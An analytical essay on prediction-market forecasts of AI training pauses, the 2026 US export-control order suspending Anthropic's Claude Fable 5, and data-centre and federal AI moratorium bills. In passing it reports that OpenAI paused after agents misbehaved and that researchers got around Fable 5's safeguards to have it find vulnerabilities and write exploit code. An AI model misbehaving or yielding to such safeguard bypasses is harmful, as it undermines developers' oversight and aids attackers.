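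Anthropic had no such problem by November, because it had just raised $81 billion by going public. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage about the delay from Amodei's essay. Amodei gives two main purposes, better protection of the model's weights against theft and better alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). He denies that any incident prompted the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses followed misbehaviour by agents.

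The delay counts as a pause of training only if one can pause training that has not begun. It is certainly a pause in the development of a model, which should meet Kalshi's wording. It also comes close to the Metaculus wording, although Amodei spoke of delaying one model and never announced a limit on size. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard for "the next generation of models", which sounds like a rule for every run of that size. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which is consistent with a pause of all runs above a certain size.

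Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead an employee to speak out. The company also made changes that are hard to explain as part of a normal training cycle. According to UA.News, it had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei conceded that the smaller experiments would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

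The progress a developer loses in a six-week delay depends on its speed. Weeks before the essay, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, mentions the estimate. At that speed, a developer loses as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks in late 2025. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but it would probably still reassure a chief executive considering the next pause.

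### Did Kalshi pay out?

Read literally, the Kalshi contract's terms mean it should have ended in August. The contract expires early if a qualifying event occurs, and Kalshi must settle it by the next day unless the exchange reviews the outcome. It is unclear how the price moved after June, whether Kalshi has settled the contract and, if so, on what evidence.

A trader holding No could have objected that OpenAI was fixing its computer security rather than pausing for safety. That objection seems weak, because OpenAI also held back its largest training run until it had more evidence of alignment. The trader could also have waited for The New York Times to report a pause, since the rules summary lists no other source. If the exchange could not determine the result, its terms would let it decide the payouts itself.

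The wording has another problem, which has grown since traders first complained about it. OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely pause some of their work. Under the monitoring system that Help Net Security describes, OpenAI's staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Anthropic, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on better ones. Each is arguably a pause in AI research for safety reasons. If Kalshi lists the same contract for 2027, a literal reader should put the chance of Yes close to 100%, and the price will mostly reflect how literally traders expect Kalshi to read its rules.

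### A 40% price in October

On 10 October 2026 Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that such a pause had been a fringe idea a few months earlier and that the price was "far too high" for them to ignore. The site's reason was that traders had real money at risk, but the strength of that argument depends on how much, which is unclear. Polymarket also gains attention by publicising surprising prices, so the prices it posts are not a random sample.

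If the rate were constant, a 40% chance of a pause in three weeks would mean Anthropic pausing about nine times a year. The Kalshi price in June had implied one pause every four years from four companies together. Traders must have been expecting something specific in October, unless the rules were very loose or a few people had pushed up the price.

They had some grounds for expecting an announcement. OpenAI had paused twice since the summer, and Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all backed him in public, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Anthropic also had less to lose from a pause than before. In late September thezvi had argued that OpenAI's cancelled release left Anthropic with a clear lead, and that it could safely hold back its larger models until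 about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. This is a good reason to think that company pauses come in clusters, since developers lose less by stopping once a competitor has stopped.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and International Business Times remarked that the industry's first week of October "did not look like a pause". Such releases are weaker evidence against a pause than they seem, because an October launch mostly reflects training decisions from earlier in the year.

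The contract's exact rules and result are unclear, but the timing of Anthropic's next known pause suggests that a Yes resolution would have been hard to justify. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November, a month after the deadline, and the pretraining was due to start in November at the earliest. If the rules required an announcement or an actual interruption by 31 October, the delay met neither condition. He wrote that the company had "recently decided" on it, so Anthropic may well have been discussing it while people were trading, and a trader could have judged the company's intentions correctly but lost the bet because of the deadline.

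### What a company-pause price implies about governments

Kalshi's terms do not require a company to pause by choice. If a government ordered OpenAI to stop a training run on safety grounds and OpenAI obeyed, Yes should pay out. The price should therefore be at least as high as the probability of such an order. If traders expected Kalshi to count a forced stop, the June 2026 price of 13% was thus a rough upper limit on the chance that a government would stop training at one of the four companies before 2027. That limit did not cover orders that only block a release, orders against other developers such as Meta, or laws that take effect later.

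Once the companies began pausing by themselves, a contract's price was no longer a useful ceiling on the chance of a government order. Because of OpenAI's August announcement, such a contract is almost certain to pay out whether that chance is 1% or 50%.

An alarming incident can lead a company to pause and a legislature to order one. The Insider reports that a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta demanding that they stop developing AI. But a voluntary pause could also make a government order less likely, because a politician who would rather not regulate can point to it as proof that the companies are dealing with the problem. Amodei rejects that inference, and UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure "widespread compliance".

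Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed stopping or pausing AI development in the same essay that announced the company's six-week delay, so the delay was not a sign that he favoured a general halt. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, which he evidently finds acceptable, while a year's halt would use up all of it. He does want laws that slow development, including some that would block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

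Anthropic has also argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. A summary published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes a report in which Anthropic considers a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. That argument favours government involvement, since companies can hardly inspect each other's data centres abroad. It also means that companies can continue a series of short pauses for years without a government joining in.

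A company pause should raise a forecaster's probability of a government order only slightly, because companies have their own reasons to pause. Suppose she starts at 5% for an order within a year. She expects a company to pause first in 90% of the cases where an order is coming, and to pause anyway in 60% of those where it isn't. After a company pause, her estimate should rise to about 7%.

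## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and the markets on it

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, three days after the company released them. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet several hundred thousand dollars on when Americans would get them back.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June. On the same day it gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to defend software against hackers. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, the company received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*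 (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, got his last reply at 6:57 pm Pacific time, just over four and a half hours after the directive.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

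The order was based on export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Export rules can apply within the US because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may count as a "deemed export". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

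The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same code. This is the company's own account. When the order arrived, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

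The government's directive restricted release but did not stop any training. Anthropic could continue to train Fable's successor, although its foreign employees could not use the two models in their work. The company complained that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but even that halt would have left every developer free to train.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests.

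### What traders had priced before 12 June

Nobody seems to have bet on an order like this before it arrived. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, lists more than $1.2 million of trading on whether a Claude Mythos model would be released by 9 June, and about as much on whether Claude 5 would be released by the end of the month. Those traders were betting on release dates, so they had no reason to consider whether the model would still be available a week later.

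The closest earlier contract was on whether a US ban on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would become enforceable against most Americans by the end of June 2025. In the first half of that year, 534 traders bet $162,000 on the contract, and the deadline passed without such a ban.

Traders knew that the government and Anthropic were on bad terms. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Traders priced the damage to the company's value. Astral Codex Ten noted that the chance of a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% after the designation, then recovered to 83%. The chance that the government would block a model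 can't be worked out from those prices.

A 2023 forecast comes closer. Participants in the AI Pathways workshop gave a 7% chance that the US would restrict access to models through an API by 2027. The directive arguably did that, because it covered foreign users of Anthropic's API, though the forecasters probably had in mind a general rule rather than a letter to one company. If it counts, two of the four US policies in that group of forecasts have happened, the first being the reporting rule of October 2023. The executive branch introduced both without a new law, and the government later withdrew both.

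### Two questions about one shutdown

By 14 June Polymarket had separate contracts on when Fable 5 would return to US customers and on when the government would withdraw the directive. Under their rules, either event could happen without the other.

Struct's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* reproduces the full rules on the model's return. A Yes required Anthropic to make the model publicly available in the United States. Closed tests and private access did not count, which ruled out the approval of Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 26 June. A return that still excluded people by nationality was enough, so Anthropic could have settled the question as Yes by checking users' citizenship, with the directive still fully in force.

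The withdrawal contract, Polymarket's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026), would resolve to Yes if Trump, the government or Anthropic officially announced that the directive had been "rescinded, waived, modified, or otherwise lifted". The title uses only the word "rescinds", so a trader who skipped the rules could have missed that a waiver might qualify.

The difference mattered because both questions had a 30 June deadline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced the end of the controls late that day. But users had to wait until 1 July, when 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable* recorded at 3:30 pm that the model was available. A bet that the controls would be withdrawn by 30 June should therefore have won, while a bet that the model would return by then should have lost.

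A one-day difference also affected Kalshi's contracts on the return. Their deadline was "before Jul 1", while Polymarket's was "by July 1", so Fable 5's return on 1 July met Polymarket's deadline but missed Kalshi's.

### Ten days of falling prices

Traders at first expected a quick settlement. On 14 June, Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) showed a 56% chance of a return by 22 June and 76% by 1 July. A day later the 1 July figure was 78.5%, and total trading had reached about $147,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026).

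They were much less sure that the government would withdraw the order. They put the chance of a withdrawal by 30 June at 38% on 14 June, when only $303 had been traded on that deadline, and at 49% two days later. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) reported 93 traders and $12,650 in trades by then. The gap of about 30 points between the two questions suggests that many traders expected Anthropic to restore Americans' access while the ban on foreigners remained. In fact, the government withdrew the order first, and everyone regained access at the same time.

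| Date | Exchange | Last day that counted | Price of a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Polymarket | 1 July | 76% |
| 15 June | Polymarket | 1 July | 78.5% |
| 22 June, before the day's fall | Kalshi | 30 June | 62% |
| 22 June, after it | Kalshi | 30 June | 41% |
| 23 June | Kalshi | 30 June | 36% |
| 24 June | Polymarket | 1 July | 65% |

The Kalshi prices come from Octagon's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* (2026), a market analysis page. Trading in the six Kalshi contracts it lists had reached about $260,000 by 23 June, including $155,000 on whether access would return before 1 July.

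False news may have added to the price swings. On 22 June Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026) retracted an article claiming that the model was back. Octagon's commentary repeats the claim and dates the return to 18 June, when Kalshi's price for a return before 1 July rose from 49% to 69%. The price fell by 21 points on the day of the retraction. The timing is consistent with the false report affecting the price, but such a small site seems unlikely to have moved the market alone. Octagon attributes the fall to the end of a free trial, which is hard to believe because nobody could use the model.

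FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, considered the news on 20 June and gave a median return date of 2 July, with a 90% chance of a return by 28 August. It relied mainly on signs that the government was softening. Trump had told Axios that Anthropic "behaved very responsibly", and officials had conceded that no model could be made completely immune to such bypasses. If talks failed, an identity-checking policy due to take effect around 8 July would still let Anthropic readmit Americans. But Politico had reported on 18 June that a resolution was still "a ways off".

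### The jump of 24 June

According to reports on 24 June, the market price for Claude Fable 5 returning in the following week jumped from 15% to 60%, and some people suspected inside knowledge. Prices 24 hours apart show a smaller jump, perhaps because the price had dipped in between. The figures below combine the closing prices and daily changes in Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, a page from a site that tracks Polymarket.

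| Return to US customers by | Late on 23 June | Late on 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 26.5% | 25% |
| 1 July | 28% | 65% |
| 31 July | 68% | 91% |
| 31 August | 75% | 93% |
| 31 December | 86% | 96% |

The pattern is suspicious because it is so specific. Traders became slightly less confident of a return by 26 June but far more confident of one by 1 July. The chance implied by prices of a return between 27 June and 1 July rose from 1.5% on 23 June to 40% a day later. The government eased the controls on Mythos 5 two days after the jump and lifted them altogether four days after that. Many people could have known that a deal was close, since Anthropic was working with several government departments as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

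However, the price on 23 June was probably already too low. Kalshi's traders gave a 36% chance of a return before 1 July, while Polymarket's gave 28% even though their contract allowed an extra day. Anyone who noticed the gap could have bought on Polymarket without inside information, and the softening that FutureSearch had described was public. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by August 31?* (2026) shows that $27,800 of the $45,100 ever traded on the August contract changed hands in those 24 hours, but such heavy trading would be expected after either a leak or a public rumour. Kalshi bars insiders from this market too, but no insider is known to have been caught trading on either exchange.

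The confidence may not have lasted. On 30 June, about a day before the model returned, Orrery's contract *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* was apparently priced at only about 24%. But the contract had just opened, and the 24% may be an opening quote at which hardly anyone had traded.

### Who was right

Buyers on 23 June did best, paying 28 cents for a contract that should have paid a dollar about a week later. Zvi Mowshowitz had argued that the August odds were too high. Fable 5 came back two months before that deadline, so a bet on his view would have lost. That is only weak evidence against him, because someone who thinks 93% should be 80% still expects the event to happen. But FutureSearch had already reached 90% for almost the same date before the jump, which makes 93% look reasonable.

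FutureSearch's median was wrong by one day, which is impressive, though it is only one forecast. The early Polymarket traders also look good. Their 78.5% for 1 July gets a Brier score of 0.046 (lower is better), while the market's 28% on 23 June, eight days later, gets 0.518. If the return had slipped to 2 July, the scores would have been 0.616 and 0.078.

Some Kalshi users had called betting against an early return a "cash cow". That bet won by less than a day on the contract for a return before 1 July and lost on the contract for a return before 10 July.

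### Bets on the next removal

After the model returned, Polymarket traders could bet on whether the government would remove public access to another model before the end of 2026. In early July, Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* showed 44%, with $5,500 traded. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?* showed 31%, with $10,400 traded. On 15 July, the market on a ban of an open-source model, one whose weights anyone can download, was at 17%.

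The 44% and the 31% are compatible. If removals at Anthropic and elsewhere are independent, they imply a 19% chance that the government would remove a model from at least one other developer. Traders evidently thought Anthropic was at greater risk than all its competitors combined, which is understandable after the supply-chain dispute. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

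The 17% is harder to reconcile with the other two. If a ban on a leading open-source model would also count as removing a major model, it accounts for nearly all of the 19%. That leaves about 2% for all closed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI combined, which seems far too low, since Washington had just asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The 17% probably means very little. According to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026), only $261.55 had ever been traded on the question, and the best bid and ask were five cents apart.

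The 44% also looks too high. At a constant rate, it would mean a 69% chance of another removal within a year. The government had issued one such order in the three years and three months since GPT-4's release, and that rate gives about 14% for the second half of 2026. A first use of a legal power makes a second more likely, but the settlement also gave officials earlier access to Anthropic's models, so they can object before release, as they did with GPT-5.6. Asking a company to hold back an unreleased model is gentler than ordering a removal, and it takes away no public access.

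A second directive identical to the first might not remove public access if Anthropic could by then exclude foreigners and keep serving Americans. Under the rules for the open-source question, a ban counts only if the government intends to stop the general public in the United States from getting or using the model. The Fable directive targeted foreign nationals, so it would probably have failed that test. A ban that passed the test would count even if it were temporary or had not yet taken effect.

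It is unclear how the three prices have moved since July. No second removal is known to have followed. If the daily risk stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would by itself have lowered the prices from 44% to about 9% by 1 December, from 31% to about 6%, and from 17% to about 3%.

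## Markets on US legislation, and what they mean by a moratorium

The US government removed Claude Fable 5 from public use in June 2026 without a new law. Traders have also bet on whether legislators will restrict AI, and some of those questions have "moratorium" in the title. The word means a stop to building permits in one question and a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws in others. It does not mean a halt to training in any of them.

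### A moratorium on buildings

On 17 December 2025 Polymarket opened a contract titled "AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?". It resolves Yes if a bill that stops approvals for new AI data centres, or for major expansions, becomes law "anywhere in the United States" by the end of 2026. The full rules, which Orrery's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* reproduces, mention training only in a list of possible uses for a data centre. Even if the contract resolved Yes, a company could still train models in its existing data centres and build the next one in another state.

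The word "anywhere" makes the event much more likely. According to commentary on a Japanese-language copy of the market page, Polymarket's *AIデータセンターの一時停止は2027年以前に合格しましたか?*, bills were advancing in 20 states by mid-May 2026. If each had an independent 12% chance of becoming law, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would pass.

The market's price was 25.5% in mid-March, according to PolyPulse's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*. It rose from 28% to 96% during April and stood at 93% on 14 May, with about $50,000 traded since the market opened. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* lists fifty trades over about five days in May, only one of them for more than $100.

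### Maine's bill and the April jump

The obvious explanation for the rise is a bill in Maine. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reports that the state's legislature voted in April to bar agencies and towns, until November 2027, from approving data centres that use 20 megawatts or more. The House vote was 79 to 62. No other state legislature had passed such a moratorium.

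Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her veto letter, she supported a moratorium in principle and objected only that the bill did not exempt a project at a former mill in the town of Jay (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). Five days later, the House voted 72 to 65 in favor of overriding the veto, 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

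Maine's bill could explain why the price first rose, but probably not why it stayed high. The price jumped from about 48% to 85% around 22 April, when the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, and traders may have expected her to sign it. On the day she vetoed it, the price dipped only to 78% and was back at 81% that evening. It then rose further, although the override failed. Traders counting on Maine should have sold, so it seems more likely that by then they expected another state to act, or had noticed that the rules did not clearly require a state to act at all.

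### New York's order and New York's bill

By the summer New York had a data centre moratorium, but it did not come from the bill that the legislature had passed. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports that the bill passed on 4 June, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. For one year, the bill would stop the state's environmental regulator from issuing permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. It exempts projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

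Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she instead announced a year-long halt by executive order, two months after ruling out a "flat-out moratorium". WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) notes that the order applies only to data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not meet Polymarket's condition, because an executive order isn't a bill.

A trader could easily have thought that Hochul had signed the legislature's bill, because Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* wrongly reported that she had. Under the contract's rules, official information is the main evidence, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts, so enough articles repeating the mistake could have led to a wrong payout.

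The bill was still on Hochul's desk on 23 November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, which is also the contract's deadline, and a signature counts even if the moratorium starts later. Her incentive to sign seems weak, because she already has a moratorium to show voters and a trade group that includes Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prefers her order to the stricter bill. However, a poll in August found voters supporting her order by two to one. On 24 November she signed what WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) describes as a five-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots. This is a different use of the word and does not settle any of these contracts.

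Holders of Yes have another argument, which doesn't depend on Hochul. In June the town board of East Fishkill, north of New York City, passed a three-year moratorium on data centres. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that the moratorium blocked a one-gigawatt project that could have been the largest in the state. East Fishkill is in the United States, and New York towns legislate through local laws, so its moratorium could count as US legislation. A holder of No could answer that the rules name the US government as the main source of evidence, and that it would be an unlikely source for a town board's decisions.

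According to the market page, local governments had passed more than 54 such moratoriums by mid-May. If one of them were enough, the contract should already have paid out, but it was trading at 93% at the time and was still open on 12 June. Apparently no state has enacted a qualifying bill since then, so the May price looks too high unless local moratoriums count.

Even Hochul's signature might not end the dispute over whether the bill counts. The rules cover a moratorium on facilities that a law describes as AI data centres "or similar", or a moratorium on all data centres. A bill limited to large data centres, whatever their use, arguably fits neither description. The UMA holders who vote on Polymarket disputes would probably accept it, because nearly everyone reads these bills as a response to AI. According to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, a Wall Street Journal investigation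 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets, and that at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five. It is unclear whether anyone has settled the data-centre contract.

### A moratorium on state laws

In 2025 "AI moratorium" usually meant a proposal to regulate AI less. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's budget bill, with a provision barring state and local governments from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. People who wanted to slow AI development would normally have opposed this moratorium.

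Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) asked forecasters whether the Senate would pass a reconciliation bill containing a moratorium. A moratorium of any length would count, even one that applied only to states receiving certain federal funds. The question opened on 6 June on a public forecasting site that, like Metaculus, involves no betting. Reconciliation is a procedure for budget bills in which the minority cannot block a vote by filibuster, so a simple majority was enough. The main procedural obstacle was the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with little connection to the budget out of such bills.

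On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The last copy of the Good Judgment question shows a forecast of 3%, unchanged over the previous month. The forecast before the vote is unclear. The question didn't name a particular reconciliation bill, so the 3% may reflect a small chance that the Senate would pass a second one before the end of the year. It may also come from people who had stopped updating their forecasts.

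Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) did name the act, and required a moratorium of at least five years. It opened on 30 June, a day before the vote. A copy from September shows it at 0.1%, but by then the outcome was known, because Trump had signed the act without the provision.

The administration then turned to the courts. According to State of AI, an annual report on the industry, an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order made an exception for state laws on data-centre permits. This gave traders in Polymarket's data-centre contract, which opened six days later, one less reason to expect the federal government to stop the states from acting.

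### The federal safety bill

Polymarket's contract on a federal "AI safety bill" before 2027 is much closer to the subject of a pause, although it covers more than its title suggests. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces the rules. A bill signed into federal law by 31 December 2026 counts if it does at least one of these things:

- forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems or models
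- limits how AI systems can be trained, for example by restricting data that was previously available or capping the number of parameters (the values that a model learns)
- prevents AI systems from being used in certain applications, such as dealing with customers or acting on the web
- requires AI systems to include a way for humans to oversee or take part in their operation.

Only the first two provisions could restrict frontier development, and the second would also cover a copyright law that kept books out of training data. A defence bill might meet the fourth with a single clause requiring human control over an AI-guided weapon. The market price should therefore be well above the chance of a law that stops or limits large training runs.

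The contract's 2025 predecessor had the same rules, and voters did not apply them as loosely as they could have. Struct records 499 traders and $110,000 of trading on it. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* shows that the contract still resolved No, although the act could be called a ban on using AI for a certain purpose. In the background text for a similar question, about a federal law on AI systems or their development, the RAND Forecasting Initiative explained that the act regulates the publication of content and not AI itself.

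The price of the 2026 contract fell quickly in the spring:

| Date in 2026 | Price | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 28% | $98,173 |
| Late May | 13% | about $99,000 |
| 3 June | 9% | $99,437 |

The first row comes from Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* and the last from ClearMarket. In the three weeks between them, the price fell 19 points on only about $1,300 of trading. The passing of time explains about two of those points. Orrery's page of the same title shows a seven-point fall in one day on $151.51 of trading. Orrery suggests that traders may have been "reading new information", but at that volume one person closing a position would be enough to cause the fall.

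The lower price was probably the better forecast. On 10 June Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous AI deployments, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Two days later the government blocked his company's model, but it used export controls, which would not have counted.

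Metaculus forecasters seem to have agreed with the June traders. In September 2025 they gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, which is about 12% a year at a constant rate. On the same basis, the Polymarket price of 9% in June 2026 is about 15% a year, and the 28% in May is about 40%. The questions differ, since Metaculus counted executive orders but only measures that required safety checks, while Polymarket counted many kinds of law but nothing short of a law. Even so, 40% a year looks far too high for a Congress that had not passed such a law in 2025.

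The same Metaculus page lists a 72% chance that a new US law will regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed AI before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the 35%. Some forecasters may instead have answered which kind of AI a law would treat more strictly if one passed.

It is unclear how the price of the federal contract has moved since June. The passage of time alone would have lowered it from 9% to a little over 1% by 1 December. The autumn's incidents and company pauses may have raised it, but they led to a voluntary White House accord, not a statute. It is also unclear whether any exchange has opened a contract on a federal pause or licensing law since September.

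### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay announcing Anthropic's training delay also outlined a federal law. One of the law's five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model, a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei believes the wait would stop the process "from accelerating out of control".

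If a developer finished a new frontier model every six months, a legal wait would keep each model out of this work for a third to a half of the time before its successor arrived, compared with about 8% under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. But the law would not stop any training run, so the developer could begin training the successor at once, with older models helping its researchers.

If Congress passed only the waiting period, and did so before the relevant deadline, the questions would probably end like this:

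| Question | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, data-centre moratorium | No | The law would not affect building permits |
| Polymarket, federal AI safety bill | Probably Yes | The law would bar a model from one kind of use |
| Good Judgment Open, moratorium on state AI laws | No | States could still enforce their own laws |
| Metaculus, mandatory safety checks | No | A developer could wait without checking anything |
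| RAND, law regulating AI or its development | Yes | The law would directly regulate development |

The federal safety contract is the difficult one. A holder of No could argue that the law would only delay a use of AI, while the rules refer to preventing one, and that the rules' examples concern products, not research. But the rules set no minimum length for a restriction. The law would also arguably limit how AI systems can be trained, because for two or three months a developer could not use its best model to help train the next. A holder of Yes could therefore make two separate arguments, either of which would be enough. Barnett's 2023 market would have been less favourable to Yes, since it required a restriction on large training runs themselves.

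Another of Amodei's proposals sounds much stronger than the waiting period but might be less certain to satisfy the contract. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes it as giving the government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. Such a law would not itself forbid any model, so the contract's first condition would arguably still be unmet on the day Trump signed the law. The waiting period would apply to every new frontier model from the start.

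Senator Bernie Sanders has backed two bills that would settle different contracts. He and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which should count as forbidding the creation of specific systems. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal moratorium on AI data centres, which would settle the data-centre contract but probably not the safety one.

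Congress could also combine two opposite kinds of moratorium in a compromise that limits what developers may do and, in return, stops states from regulating them. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes any broad override of state law. Amodei published his outline only a month before the federal contract's deadline, so Congress would be very unlikely to pass it in time even if members liked it.

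## Forecasts of an international moratorium or a US–China agreement

American law binds American developers, and Amodei's main argument against stopping is that China would carry on. An enforced international moratorium would remove that objection. On 25 March 2026 Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of one by the end of 2033 at 23%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) The question's author set four conditions, all of which must hold:

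- A treaty, policy or coordinated set of national policies aims to halt the training of frontier systems beyond some threshold, or limits computation or capabilities in order to prevent AGI. It has to be binding or enforced.
- It applies to frontier systems, such as models trained above a FLOP threshold or models that policymakers describe as a catastrophic risk. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count.
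- Either the US, China, the EU and the UK all adopt it, or a smaller group adopts it and commits to imposing it on everyone else. The smaller group would need to use sanctions or similar pressure and credibly threaten to go further, possibly with cyber or military attacks.
- It has real means of enforcement, such as chip controls, inspections or penalties. If the intent to enforce is unclear, the answer is No by default.

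A halt agreed only by the US and China would not meet the third condition unless they also threatened other countries, but a US-led coalition could meet it without China. The rules set no minimum length, so a short halt would count.

At a constant yearly rate, 23% over seven years and nine months is about 3.3% a year. Apparently only nine people had traded, for a total of 3,300 mana. The page also shows 10,000 mana, which is probably the market maker's pool. If the pool was that large from the start, betting all 3,300 mana on No would have lowered a starting price of 50% only to 36%. The 23% therefore probably depends heavily on the opening probability the author chose. In *AI Doom Markets*, a post promoting this and other questions he had written, Kendiukhov warns that many of them are not liquid.

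### Why traders may leave a long-dated price alone

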